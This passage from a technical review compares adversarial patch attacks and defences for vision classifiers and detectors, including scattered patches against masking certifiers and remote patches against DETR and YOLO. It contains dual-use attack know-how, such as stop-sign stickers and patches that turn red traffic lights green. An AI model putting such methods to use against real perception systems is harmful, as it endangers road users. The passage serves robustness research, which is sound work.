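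The method keeps a stock of 1,000 patches, each aimed at a particular wrong class. For every training image, the program draws five combinations of patch and position and picks the one with the highest loss. It improves that patch for five steps, trains the classifier on the result, and moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version. Under the strongest attack, the classifier was right on 53% of test images, compared with 2% for a normally trained classifier. Drawing one combination instead of five lowered accuracy from 53% to 48%. The 5-point difference may come partly from harder positions and partly from harder patches, because the program selects both together.

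Accuracy on clean images rose from 55% to 59%, so covering the centre is not always as harmful as it was for Rao and colleagues.

The attack's starting point can greatly affect the results. A model trained with an older method, which updates a single universal patch once per training step, had 41% accuracy against attacks that started from random noise, but 9% against attacks that started from a piece or shrunken copy of a real photograph. Testing only with noise would have made the model look fairly robust.

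Metzen and colleagues trained a classifier on image-specific patches, much as Rao and colleagues did, but it was right on only 6% of images under the strongest universal attack. This conflicts with Rao and colleagues' view that image-specific training also protects against universal patches. They based that view on the low error they measured with one target class. The two set-ups differ a lot, though, because Metzen and colleagues' patches covered more than twice the share of the image and their training used only five attack steps.

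A defence can make gradient-based attacks fail by making the gradients uninformative, while leaving the model as vulnerable as before. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the patch's position and content, and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. Under this attack, Metzen and colleagues' classifier was right on 56.9% of images, slightly more than under the strongest gradient attack, so uninformative gradients probably don't explain its robustness.

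They applied the same training to a traffic-light detector, this time with patches that never overlapped an annotated light. Each patch covered 0.45% of the image. Under attack, the normal detector's mAP fell from 0.41 to 0.09, while the best patch-trained version still scored 0.38. Much of the normal detector's drop came from false detections, since its mean recall fell only from 0.47 to 0.37. A detector can evidently learn to cope with off-object patches if its training includes them. The experiment did not include a detector trained with patches on the lights, so it doesn't show whether that training would also protect against off-object patches.

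### Larger images

Later work uses images of 224×224 pixels but does not repeat the comparison between trained and untrained positions. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* shows that position still matters at this size, at least for undefended models. It tests ready-made 50×50 patches at every second pixel position in ImageNet photographs. One patch, designed to be classified as a plate, fooled a normal ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random, but at least one position worked for 84% of images.

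The same study includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The plate patch fooled it on 36% of images when placed at random and on 39% when a second network guided the patch onto the object. The model had received general adversarial training without patches, so the result does not test single-patch training.

Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, trained with patches. They criticise Wu and colleagues' grey-rectangle search because the best place for a grey rectangle may not be the best place for the finished patch. In their method, a second network takes each image and outputs the patch and its position together. This network is trained to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier is trained to lower it.

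On ImageNet, they compared the resulting classifier with two trained by rectangle search. Under attack by LaVAN patches covering 5% of the image, it classified 53.2% of images correctly, compared with 50.6% and 47.3% for the other two. Learning the position seems to help a little. But all three methods can put the training patch anywhere, so the comparison didn't test any of the models on unfamiliar positions. The attack also ran for only 50 iterations, which in Rao and colleagues' experiments was far too few to reveal the weaknesses of a patch-trained model.

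In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) show how much a better search can change the results on larger images. Their attack scores every possible patch position, updates the scores using gradients, and places the patch at the highest-scoring position, so the patch can jump across the image instead of moving two pixels at a time. If the patch stays in one place too long without success, the attack draws new scores at random. An ensemble combines two versions of this attack with the random search of Croce and colleagues.

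They trained a ResNet-34 against 14×14 patches on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested it on 500 images with one such patch, which covers 0.4% of the picture. The model's accuracy was 80.0% on clean images, 73.0% under Rao and colleagues' attack and 39.6% under the ensemble. On CIFAR10, with 5×5 patches, the figures were 89.5%, 73.1% and 55.9%. The greedy two-pixel search may have made the location-optimised models of 2020 look more robust than they were.

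Position search only partly explains the difference. The two versions of Zhong and Liu's attack choose positions the same way but update pixel values differently. The first changes only the pixels currently under the patch, while the second also prepares values for positions the patch might move to. On the larger images, the patch-trained model's accuracy was 41.2% under the first version and 71.2% under the second.

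## Classifier experiments with several separated patches

Two experiments attack rectangle-trained classifiers with a patch in several pieces, with very different results. Wu and colleagues put adversarial stickers on digital images of stop signs, and their best model still recognised 90.5% of the signs. He and colleagues scattered small pieces over CIFAR10 photographs. When the pieces had the same total area as the training rectangle, a rectangle-trained model classified only 0.9% of the photographs correctly. The most likely explanation is that the stickers had to stay in fixed places, while the attack could put the scattered pieces wherever they did the most damage. The experiments also differ in other ways, so neither result is conclusive on its own.

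### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced the sticker attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), produces black and white stickers that look like graffiti. The same attack worked better on some parts of a sign than on others, so they looked for the parts where their classifier was weakest and put the stickers there. In the laboratory, the undefended classifier labelled every photograph of the stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

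Wu and colleagues simulated these stickers on 40 stop signs from LISA, a collection of US road signs. The images were 32×32 pixels, and the classifier was a small convolutional network with 16 classes. They trained it against one rectangle of either 7×7 or 10×5 pixels, about 5% of the image. In the full search, they tried a grey rectangle at every second pixel position. In a faster version, they first measured how sensitive the loss was to the pixels in each possible rectangle, then tried the grey rectangle only at the ten most sensitive positions.

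The table shows accuracy in per cent. The attack optimises the stickers' colours separately for each image, and any wrong label counts as a success.

| Model | Stop signs, no attack | 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | All signs, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 25 | 98.7 |
| Trained on faint noise over the whole image | 97.5 | 57.5 | 45 | 42.5 | 97.0 |
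| Randomised smoothing | 100 | 70 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 98.2 |
| Trained on a 7×7 square, fast search | 100 | 85 | 85.5 | 84 | 95.8 |
| Trained on a 7×7 square, full search | 100 | 92 | 92 | 90.5 | 92.5 |

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label. Training on a single square worked much better than either general-purpose defence, although no training image had separate stickers. This training lowered the full-search model's accuracy on unattacked signs of all classes by about 6 percentage points.

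The 90.5% probably overstates the protection a little, because the table gives the best results from the 16 versions Wu and colleagues trained. These versions combined two rectangle shapes, two search methods and four numbers of optimisation steps. After 1,000 attack steps, their accuracies ranged from 71% to 90.5% and averaged 81.5%. With only 40 signs, chance alone can move a figure near 90% by about 9 points in either direction. But even the worst version was far above the ordinary model's 25%, so some of the protection clearly carried over from one rectangle to several stickers.

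The difficulty of the test is harder to judge because Wu and colleagues describe the sticker mask only as "a collection of small rectangles" and don't give the number of stickers or their total area. If the stickers covered less than the 49 pixels of the training square, the attacker could change fewer pixels than in training. The study also includes no attack with one solid block of the same area, so its results can't be used to measure how much the division itself reduced accuracy.

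The attacker could not move the stickers either, because Wu and colleagues reused the mask from the original attack, which puts them where an undefended classifier was weak. Training may have made the classifier more robust to stickers in those places and left it vulnerable elsewhere, as it did with Rao and colleagues' single border patches. A fair attack would choose new sticker positions for the rectangle-trained sign classifier. Optimising the colours for longer would probably make little difference, since accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 steps.

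### Other shapes and larger areas

Wu and colleagues also tried three other fixed masks on faces and traffic signs: a combination of triangles and a circle, a large triangle, and a heart that covered 8% of the face. They report that the protection carried over to all three. The protected model also did better than the ordinary one when the attack changed individual pixels chosen for their influence on the output. These tests make it less likely that the sticker result was specific to one mask, but none of them let the attacker move several solid patches around the image.

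The protection did not extend to faint noise over a whole face. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, the ordinary face classifier was right on 1.7% of images and a rectangle-trained one on 1.1%. On traffic signs, rectangle training raised accuracy against the same noise from 61.6% to between 76.6% and 79.5%. These results are relevant to scattered patches whose pieces are small and change the image only slightly, although faint noise is not itself a patch attack.

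Wu and colleagues' tests with larger single patches give some idea of what extra area alone can do. They trained face classifiers on rectangles covering about 10% of the image, then attacked them with universal square patches. One model, trained on the 100×50 rectangle with full search, had these accuracies:

| Area of the single test patch | Ordinary model | Rectangle-trained model |
|---|---|---|
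| 10% | 41.2% | 97.8% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 24.2% |

Two patches of the training size would cover 20%, the area at which this model began to fail against one solid square. Other versions were between 57% and 92% accurate at that size. An attack with two full-sized patches could therefore succeed just because of the total area they cover.

### Scattered pieces against a rectangle-trained model

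He and colleagues ran a harder test with DorPatch, which chooses the positions of its pieces as well as their colours. They attacked a ResNet-110, a deep convolutional network from Wu and colleagues' published code, which had been trained on CIFAR10 images with one 11×11 rectangle covering 11.8% of each. They also attacked a different network, WRN28-4, trained on faint noise over the whole image. The next table gives percentage accuracy on images that the attacked model had classified correctly without a patch.

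| Patch budget, share of image | Ordinary ResNet-110 | Rectangle-trained ResNet-110 | Ordinary WRN28-4 | Noise-trained WRN28-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 11.9 | 64.7 | 10.8 | 70.7 |
| 3% | 2.3 | 29.6 | 0.6 | 57.3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 31.4 |
| 12% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 13.0 |

Rectangle training raised accuracy a lot at the smallest budget, but the benefit shrank as the budget grew. DorPatch fooled the trained model on about 70% of images using patches with a total area one quarter that of the training rectangle. When the patches had the same total area as the rectangle, the trained model did hardly better than the ordinary one.

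This is the strongest evidence so far that single-patch training can fail against a scattered patch. It tests a patch-trained model, and the attacker has full access to the network. It does not include an attack on the same model with one solid block, so some of the failure may come from a weakness that a single patch could also exploit.

Rao and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between one patch and scattered pieces. Their best-trained CIFAR10 model correctly classified 54.9% of images under attack by one movable patch covering 6.25% of the image. The ResNet-110 correctly classified 7.0% when DorPatch's scattered pieces covered 6%. But the networks and training patches differed, and DorPatch searches for up to 10,000 steps, compared with Rao and colleagues' 1,000. Better search matters, but Zhong and Liu's stronger single-patch attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by only about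 17 points, much less than the gap of about 48 points here. Scattering probably contributed too, although these figures don't show how much.

The pieces may also have been very small. DorPatch builds a patch from square groups of pixels, normally 7×7. On a 224×224 image, a 3% budget allows about 30 such groups, some of which may touch. On a 32×32 image, one group would cover 4.8%, more than the two smallest budgets in the table. He and colleagues must therefore have used smaller groups or enlarged the CIFAR10 images, but they don't say which. If they enlarged the images to 224×224, each group would correspond to one original pixel, and the test would be closer to an attack on isolated pixels than to one with a few stickers.

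DorPatch also limits how much its pieces change the image, to make them hard to notice. This may be why the noise-trained network was more robust than the rectangle-trained one at every budget, since scattered, faint changes resemble its training noise more than they resemble one block of strong colours. The two networks have different architectures, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the rectangle-trained model may have failed partly because the pieces were faint, and not only because they were separate.

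He and colleagues expect that training on DorPatch examples would be an effective defence, but they did not try it because they consider it too computationally intensive. Each of the attack's many steps processes 128 partly covered copies of the image, so training on scattered patches would require an approximation that needs much less computation. The resulting model might resist only the weaker attack used in training, as happened with some single-patch models.

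DorPatch is less effective when the attacker can't access the model. Patches with a 6% budget, made for an ordinary DenseNet-121, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 45.3% of images. He et al. did not test how well patches made for an ordinary model transfer to a rectangle-trained one.

### Scattered patches and masking

DorPatch mainly targeted PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of the image and compares the resulting labels. The underlying classifiers were trained with cutout, which blanks random squares in the training images. This is not adversarial patch training, because the squares contain no optimised pattern. Cutout alone also did not protect the ImageNet classifier. Without masking, a single patch with a 3% budget reduced its accuracy to 4.7%. The results below are therefore mostly about masking and are only indirectly relevant to patch-trained models.

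He et al. compared three attacks with the same patch budgets. LOAP (Rao et al.) moves one solid patch. RP2 spreads its patch over the places where the classifier is most sensitive. DorPatch also spreads its patch, but optimises it to keep working when part of the image is covered. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet. The masks are the size PatchCleanser uses to protect against one 3% patch.

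| Attack | 3% budget, no masking | 3% budget, with masking | 6% budget, with masking | 12% budget, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP, one movable patch | 4.7 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| RP2, scattered | 0.0 | 56.4 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| DorPatch, scattered and resistant to covering | 4.4 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

All three attacks defeated the unprotected classifier, so the large differences appear only with masking. One mask can hide the whole 3% LOAP patch. It can hide only some of RP2's pieces, but the rest often can't cause an error by themselves. An attack optimised on the complete picture isn't optimised to work with pieces missing, so hiding a few may be enough to restore the correct label. DorPatch's optimisation includes many partly covered versions of the image, so its pieces are optimised to work even when some are hidden.

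Agreement between the wrong labels also matters. Suppose a scattered patch makes the classifier label a dog as a cat under one mask and as a sofa under another. PatchCleanser then detects the disagreement and starts its second round, which may recover the right label. DorPatch avoids this by steering all the masked versions of the image towards the same wrong label.

He and colleagues also removed this preparation for being covered from DorPatch while leaving the patch scattered. With a 3% budget, accuracy under PatchCleanser rose from 10.2% to 86.7%, nearly as high as against the single LOAP patch. Removing the part that spreads the pieces evenly left accuracy almost unchanged, at 9.0%. Scattering is necessary to defeat masks that could cover a single patch, but by itself it may achieve very little. RP2 does better than the version of DorPatch without the preparation, perhaps because RP2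 has no comparable limit on how visible the changes are.

The comparison is clearest at the 3% budget. At 12%, a solid patch is also too large for the small masks, so an attacker could try to design one that still works when partly covered. He et al. did not test such a patch. When they used PatchCleanser with masks large enough for a 12% patch, accuracy was 78.9% under LOAP, 22.2% under RP2 and 1.0% under DorPatch. The ranking of the three attacks therefore doesn't depend on the masks being too small.

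The attacks ranked in the same order on CIFAR10. With a 3% budget and the small masks, accuracy was 96.8% under LOAP, 77.7% under RP2 and 13.2% under DorPatch. RP2 was noticeably weaker on CIFAR10 than on ImageNet, which is another reason not to treat one scattered attack as representative of the others.

### Wrong answers that pass the certificate test

With a 3% budget and the small masks, 49.8% of the ImageNet images attacked by DorPatch got a wrong label and passed PatchCleanser's certification test. The share was 0.8% for RP2 and zero for LOAP. With a 12% budget, DorPatch's share rose to 87.1%.

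This does not refute the certificate, because the certificate assumes one patch that fits under a mask, and a widely scattered patch does not. If a picture already carries a scattered patch, agreement under all pairs of masks means only that one further patch of the permitted size could not change the label, which may already be wrong. A user who does not know whether the picture was clean to begin with may therefore read "certified" as "correct".

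He and colleagues also tried PatchCleanser's extension to two patches, but ran only the first of its two rounds, which took 630 classifications per image. The full procedure would have needed about 198,000. On ImageNet, accuracy under DorPatch rose from 10.2% to 16.3% with a 3% budget and from 1.2% to 3.1% with a 6% budget. The small gain is not surprising, because two masks can't hide about 30 groups spread across the picture. The result is only weak evidence about a patch in two pieces, which is the case two masks are meant to handle.

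### Defences that look for the patch

Some other defences try to find and weaken the patch. Local gradient smoothing reduces sharp changes in colour, and digital watermarking covers areas where the output is unusually sensitive to the pixels. He and colleagues tested both on ImageNet with a 3% budget. Under LOAP, which uses one solid patch, accuracy was 99.9% with smoothing and 98.4% with watermarking. As with masking, accuracy was much lower under DorPatch, which spreads the same area around the image. It was 35.9% with smoothing and 19.6% with watermarking.

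Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, found a similar weakness with real stickers. All 90 of their photographs of road signs with stickers fooled an ordinary classifier. Watermarking restored the correct label on 22.2% of them, and local smoothing restored it on none.

They give two reasons. First, plain black and white stickers have little texture, so a defence that looks for highly textured areas may miss them. Second, the stickers work together with the sign underneath, instead of drawing the network's attention to one spot as a typical patch does. In one of their examples, the network's attention covered nearly the whole sign, so masking that area would have hidden the sign.

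Finding the pieces seems to be a large part of the problem. When Zhao and Stamm gave the defence the approximate sticker positions, swapping dark and light pixels there restored the correct label on 92.2% of the signs. Without the positions, the best version recovered 41%, by filling in many random sets of small regions from their surroundings and combining the results. These failures don't carry over directly to a patch-trained classifier, which doesn't need to find the pieces explicitly. But they show that success against one patch is weak evidence about performance against several, even for defences that make no formal assumption about the number of patches.

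### Transformers and equal numbers of pixels

Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. In a vision transformer, a mechanism called attention can pass information between any two image tiles. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. Each image had 196 tiles of 16×16 pixels, so one tile covered about 0.5% of the image.

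In the basic attack, each extra tile increased the total attacked area. The accuracy of DeiT-B, a transformer, fell from 22.1% with one attacked tile to 1.3% with two. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 24.0% to 6.7%.

Another experiment did hold the number of changed pixels constant, at 0.5% of the image (about 250 pixels). It varied how many tiles those pixels could come from. DeiT-S is a smaller transformer. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

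| Tiles the attacker may use | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| All 196 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Spreading the pixels helped the attacker against both networks. Moving from one tile to four roughly halved the transformer's accuracy and cut the convolutional network's by more than two thirds. With a budget of 0.4%, the accuracy of the larger transformer, DeiT-B, also fell, from 32.1% with one tile to 12.1% with four.

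The transformer's accuracy probably recovers slightly beyond 16 tiles because the search fails to find the strongest attack. An attacker who may use all 196 tiles can still put every change in the best 16, so allowing more tiles can't weaken the strongest possible attack. The convolutional network showed the same effect with a budget of 0.05%. Its accuracy fell from 57.0% with one tile to 38.5% with 32, then rose to 49.2% with all tiles.

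Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between the designs to how densely the changes fill each tile. Transformers are especially vulnerable when an attacker replaces most of a tile, but they resist a few changed pixels per tile better than convolutional networks do. A transformer might therefore do better than a convolutional network against many tiny pieces but worse against a few solid ones.

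The attacker has to change nearly all 256 pixels of a single tile, but with more tiles can pick the most useful pixels, which need not be adjacent. Some of the advantage of more tiles may therefore come from having more pixels to choose from, so the experiment is not quite a test of one patch against several smaller ones. The result also may not hold for solid stickers.

None of these networks was trained on patches, but Fu and colleagues did attack two small networks trained on faint noise over the whole image, using one, two and four full tiles. The transformer's accuracy was 22.5% with one tile, 6.3% with two and 0.7% with four. The convolutional network's was 23.5%, 11.6% and 2.7%. Both remained more robust than their ordinary versions, but the extra area quickly removed most of the benefit.

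The equal-pixel results show that scattering can make an attack stronger even on a network with no patch training. DorPatch's success against the rectangle-trained model may therefore reflect this general advantage over a single block rather than a gap left by the training. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to attack both an ordinary and a patch-trained model with one block and with several pieces, then compare how much dividing the block lowers each model's accuracy. The budgets would need to be small enough for the ordinary model to classify a fair share of images correctly. In He and colleagues' test it classified at most 11.9% correctly, which left little room to measure any further loss.

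## Detector experiments with patches away from the object

A patch in one corner of a picture can make a detector miss a car on the other side, even though the detector reports each object separately. It is less clear whether training on such patches helps. Such training gave a general-purpose detector no protection in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019), but it made the traffic-light detector trained by Metzen and colleagues much more robust.

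### How a distant patch can affect a box

R-CNN, an early detector, ran its network separately on each region that might contain an object, so pixels outside a region could not affect the result for that region. This was slow. Saha and colleagues explain that faster detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN process the whole image in one pass and predict all their boxes from shared internal features.

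YOLO divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts several boxes. For each box, the network outputs an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains an object, and the probability of each class given that it does. The final score for each class is the product of the two.

A cell's prediction depends on many pixels outside the cell. Suppose each cell covers 32×32 pixels of a 416×416 image. A 3×3 filter at this resolution combines a cell with its eight neighbours, which widens the receptive field by 64 pixels. Seven successive layers of this kind widen it by 448 pixels, more than the width of the image.

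Training encourages the network to use this information because an object's surroundings help identify it. For example, a boat is more likely to be on water than on a sofa. But the same connections allow a patch in the corner of the image to lower the boat's score.

### Missed objects and false detections

A patch can lower mAP by making the detector miss real objects or by causing false detections, often on the patch itself. Only the missed objects show that the patch has an effect at a distance.

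False detections alone can sharply lower average precision (AP). Suppose that 100 images contain one dog each, and a detector finds every dog with no false boxes. Its AP is 100%. Now a patch adds ten false dog boxes to each image, all with higher confidence than the box around the real dog. The detector still finds every dog, but only 100 of its 1,100 boxes are correct, so AP falls below 10%. Something similar happened to Metzen and colleagues' ordinary traffic-light detector, which lost most of its mAP under attack but much less of its recall.

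### *DPatch* and impossible colours

The attack in *DPatch* uses a square patch of 20×20 or 40×40 pixels, usually in the top left corner. It replaces the list of true objects with a single box around the patch, then adjusts the patch's pixels until the detector's output matches that box. On Pascal VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes, a 20×20 patch aimed at the class "tv" lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1% to 0.98%. The regions the detector selected for classification, normally spread over the image, clustered around the patch.

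The patch's position seemed not to matter. With a patch aimed at the class "bike", mAP was 25.1% when the patch stayed in the corner and 25.5% when its position was random. The choice of target class mattered far more, with mAP ranging from 0.4% for "cow" to 33.5% for "boat". Some figures are inconsistent. For an attack on YOLO without a target class, the table gives a mean of zero, but the 20 class scores average 3.4%.

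Lee and Kolter point out a more serious problem with *DPatch*, that it never restricts the patch to valid colours. A patch with pixel values below 0 or above 1 isn't a valid image and can't be printed. They tried the method on YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO. With unrestricted values and the patch fixed in the corner, mAP fell from 55.4% to 9.2%. With valid colours and random positions, sizes and angles, it fell only to 39.6%.

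They think the attack's objective is also to blame. The single box around the patch belongs to one grid cell, and that cell dominates the loss. The detector can therefore satisfy most of the objective by detecting the patch as an object, while still detecting everything else in the picture.

### A valid patch at random positions

Lee and Kolter's own attack keeps the true boxes and maximises the detector's ordinary loss on them. Every grid cell that a true box overlaps contributes to the loss, so the loss rises most when the detector misses all the objects. After each update, they clipped the patch to valid colours. They ran 300,000 updates, repeated the search from five starting points and kept the best patch.

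The patch could appear anywhere in the image. The table gives mAP in per cent at 50% overlap, for three minimum confidence levels a box needs to count.

| Minimum confidence | No patch | *DPatch* method, valid colours | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. The patch removed 75% of the mAP at the lowest threshold and 82% at the highest.

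Randomly placed patches also often overlap objects. A 100×100 patch placed at random in a 416×416 image overlaps a 150×150 object in the middle about 62% of the time. Covering objects can't explain most of the damage, because the *DPatch* patches covered just as much and caused a drop of only 16 points at the lowest threshold, compared with 42 for Lee and Kolter's. At least 26 of those 42 points must therefore come from the pattern, though some of these may be due to patches that overlapped their targets, and others to false detections.

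The patch may have caused false detections. The finished patch contained zebra stripes, and at the lowest threshold zebras had the lowest AP of all classes, 1.27%, which false zebra boxes on the patch could explain. The mAP figures therefore don't show how well the patch works at a distance, although in webcam trials a printed version did hide objects it did not touch.

### Comparison with a white patch

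Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, controlled for covering by putting a plain white patch in the same place. For each image, they calculated

success = max(0, 1 − boxes with the adversarial patch / boxes with the white patch)

and averaged the result over 5,000 photographs from COCO. If the detector reports ten objects with the white patch and three with the adversarial one, success is 70%. False detections on the patch add to the box count and so lower the success rate, whereas in an mAP test they would make the attack look stronger. The measure still includes objects that the patch partly covers, so it does not isolate off-object attacks.

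They attacked YOLOv3 with a 100×100 patch, which covers 5.8% of the image, and compared three ways of placing it during optimisation. A patch optimised only at the centre reached 95% success there, but only about 18% when they moved it by even one pixel. Patches optimised at random positions reached 72.1%, or 73.5% when the position also differed between images in the same batch. Drawing positions from a window that started at the centre and gradually grew gave 68% to 69%. Repeated runs differed by up to 3.75 points, so the small differences between the patches optimised at varying positions may be due to chance.

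A patch made for one position may fail in the background because it was moved, not because the detector is robust. The nearly equal *DPatch* results for fixed and random positions don't contradict this, because they come from patches optimised under different placement rules, not from one patch moved to a new place.

### Patches next to the object

Some attacks place the patch close to the object without touching it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) attacked stop signs this way in *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, positioning the patch relative to the sign. They explain that such attacks are difficult because the sign's features stay intact, so the network can still recognise it.

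Their method lowers the detector's confidence in the stop sign directly. It can also make the internal features resemble those of the same image with a grey rectangle over the sign. If f stands for the features just before the final prediction layers, the extra loss is

‖f(image with patch) − f(image with the sign greyed out)‖

The best patches hid the sign in 66.6% of 500 test images on YOLOv3 and 58.6% on YOLOv5, compared with 24.0% and 6.7% for Lee and Kolter's method. Replacing that method's general loss with one that targets the stop sign raised its rates to 35.8% and 32.0%, so the objective accounts for part of the difference. The extra feature loss helped less, since a standard optimiser reached 62.2% and 51.0% without it or the improved step-size schedule. With 500 images, results can vary by about 4 points by chance.

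Attackers can also use several such patches at once. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, put a patch under every traffic light in the image to make YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 report red lights as green. One of their datasets has about seven lights per image. They report stable changes from red to green, although on two of the four datasets the detectors sometimes instead missed the light or reported extra lights on the patch.

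Each patch was two to three times as wide as the light. The average light was 11×23 pixels, so a square patch would have about two to four times its area. An attack with seven patches therefore controls far more pixels than an attack with one, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a light's own patch from that of its neighbours' patches.

In *CBA* (2023), patches placed outside the outlines of aircraft in aerial photographs still hid the aircraft from detectors. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) notes that such patches work better when they are larger or closer to the target.

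### Remote patches and transformers

Information from the corner of an image can reach a distant object in one layer of a transformer, but has to pass through many layers in a convolutional detector. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, used this property of transformers to attack DETR, a detector that passes features from a convolutional network through a transformer.

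The transformer receives a list of tokens, each representing one location in the image. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, all of which are lists of numbers. The score between token j's query q and token i's key k is

s_ji = q_j · k_i / √d

where d is the length of the lists. The network turns token j's scores into weights that add up to one, with token i's weight proportional to e raised to the power s_ji. It then updates token j with the weighted average of all the values.

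A single token can dominate this average. If 625 tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.16%. Raising one token's score by 5 increases its weight to 19%, and raising the score by 10 increases the weight to 97%. If the patch's token gets such a high score from every query, little information about the real objects remains in the average. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in trained transformers the queries often lie close together, far from the keys, so moving one key towards the queries can raise its score with most of them at once.

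Standard attacks mostly fail to exploit this weakness. An attack follows the gradient of the loss, and in DETR's middle layers the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added the patch token's average score, before conversion to a weight, to the attacker's objective. Against DETR, they did this only in the first transformer layer.

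A 64×64-pixel patch was placed near the top left corner of each of 100 COCO photographs, covering less than 0.64% of the image. The table gives mAP in per cent, averaged over several overlap thresholds.

| DETR version | No patch | Standard attack | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer feature map | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
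| ResNet-101, finer feature map | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

The researchers ignored boxes that lay more than half inside the patch, so false detections on the patch itself did not cause these drops. Large objects that extended under the corner stayed in the test, but the patch was too small to hide much of them, so the attack clearly works at a distance.

It is less clear whether transformer detectors are more vulnerable than convolutional ones, because the experiment did not include a purely convolutional detector. A test on classifiers suggests that they are. A 16×16 patch in the corner of a 224×224 image reduced accuracy from 80.6% to 49.0% for the convolutional ResNet-50 and from 85.0% to 0.1% for the transformer ViT-B. Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could do more harm to a convolutional network.

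Newer transformer detectors can do much better under other patch attacks. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that one of them, RF-DETR, kept an AP50 of 72.7% with no defence when attacked with a patch designed to hide people. That attack did not target attention from a remote corner, so the result is little evidence of whether RF-DETR shares DETR's weakness. Neither detector was trained against patches.

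### A corner patch that hides one class

Saha and colleagues tested whether a patch can make a detector miss objects it does not overlap. They attacked YOLOv2 with a 100×100 patch near the top left corner of a 416×416 image, covering 5.8% of the image. Each patch was designed to hide objects of one of the 20 Pascal VOC classes. For each class, they used only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch, and they removed false detections at the patch before calculating AP.

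The attack lowered the probability of the target class at the grid cells containing real objects and left the objectness scores alone. It used one universal patch per class, made from half of the images and tested on the other half. Mean AP over the classes (mAP) fell from 76.85% to 56.24%. In a related test, white patches, random noise and pieces of other pictures changed mAP by at most 0.3 points, so the damage came from the optimised pattern.

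The effect varied a lot between classes. AP fell from 79.3% to 29.7% for aeroplanes and from 87.6% to 42.1% for trains, but only from 77.4% to 77.1% for dining tables.

The attack's effect also depended strongly on patch size. A 75×75 patch lowered mAP to 72.3%, and a 50×50 patch only to 76.5%, almost the same as with no patch. Four 50×50 patches cover the same total area as the 100×100 patch. They might lower mAP very little if their effects just add up, or a lot if an attacker optimises them together, but Saha and colleagues did not test this.

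The attack was probably not as strong as it could have been, so the scores under attack may overstate how robust the detectors are. Patches optimised for individual images, with up to 250 updates each, should do more damage than universal patches, but they lowered mAP by the same 20.6 points.

### Limiting the use of context

If a detector's use of the background makes it vulnerable, limiting that use should help. Saha and colleagues' main defence, Grad-defense, adds a term to the training loss that penalises influence from outside the object's box.

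Let y be the detector's confidence in an object with box B, and let A_ijk be the activation at position (i, j) in channel k of an intermediate layer. The derivative ∂y/∂A_ijk measures how much a small change in that activation would change the confidence. They add up its size over all channels and divide by the total over all positions:

b_ij = Σ_k |∂y/∂A_ijk|

r_ij = b_ij / Σ_ij b_ij

The values r_ij add up to one, so each is the share of the total influence that comes from one position. The extra loss is

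L = −Σ r_ij, summed over the positions inside B

If 70% of the influence comes from inside the box, the loss is −0.7. Training lowers the loss towards −1, its value when no influence comes from outside. The loss depends on the size of the box, so the detector can still use a large part of the image to detect a large object.

This doesn't make the detector immune, because the derivatives describe the effect of small changes, while a patch can change the activations a lot. Each activation also has its own receptive field, so an activation inside the box may still depend on pixels outside it.

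They compared Grad-defense with several alternatives. One detector had only 1×1 filters in its later layers, so those layers could not combine neighbouring positions. Another was trained on images with objects pasted in from unrelated scenes, which made the background a less reliable clue. A third was trained with a penalty on the derivatives of the output with respect to the image's pixels. They also tried adversarial training, with 30 or 2,000 optimisation steps for each training patch. The table gives mAP in per cent under universal patches.

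| YOLOv2 version | No patch | Under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
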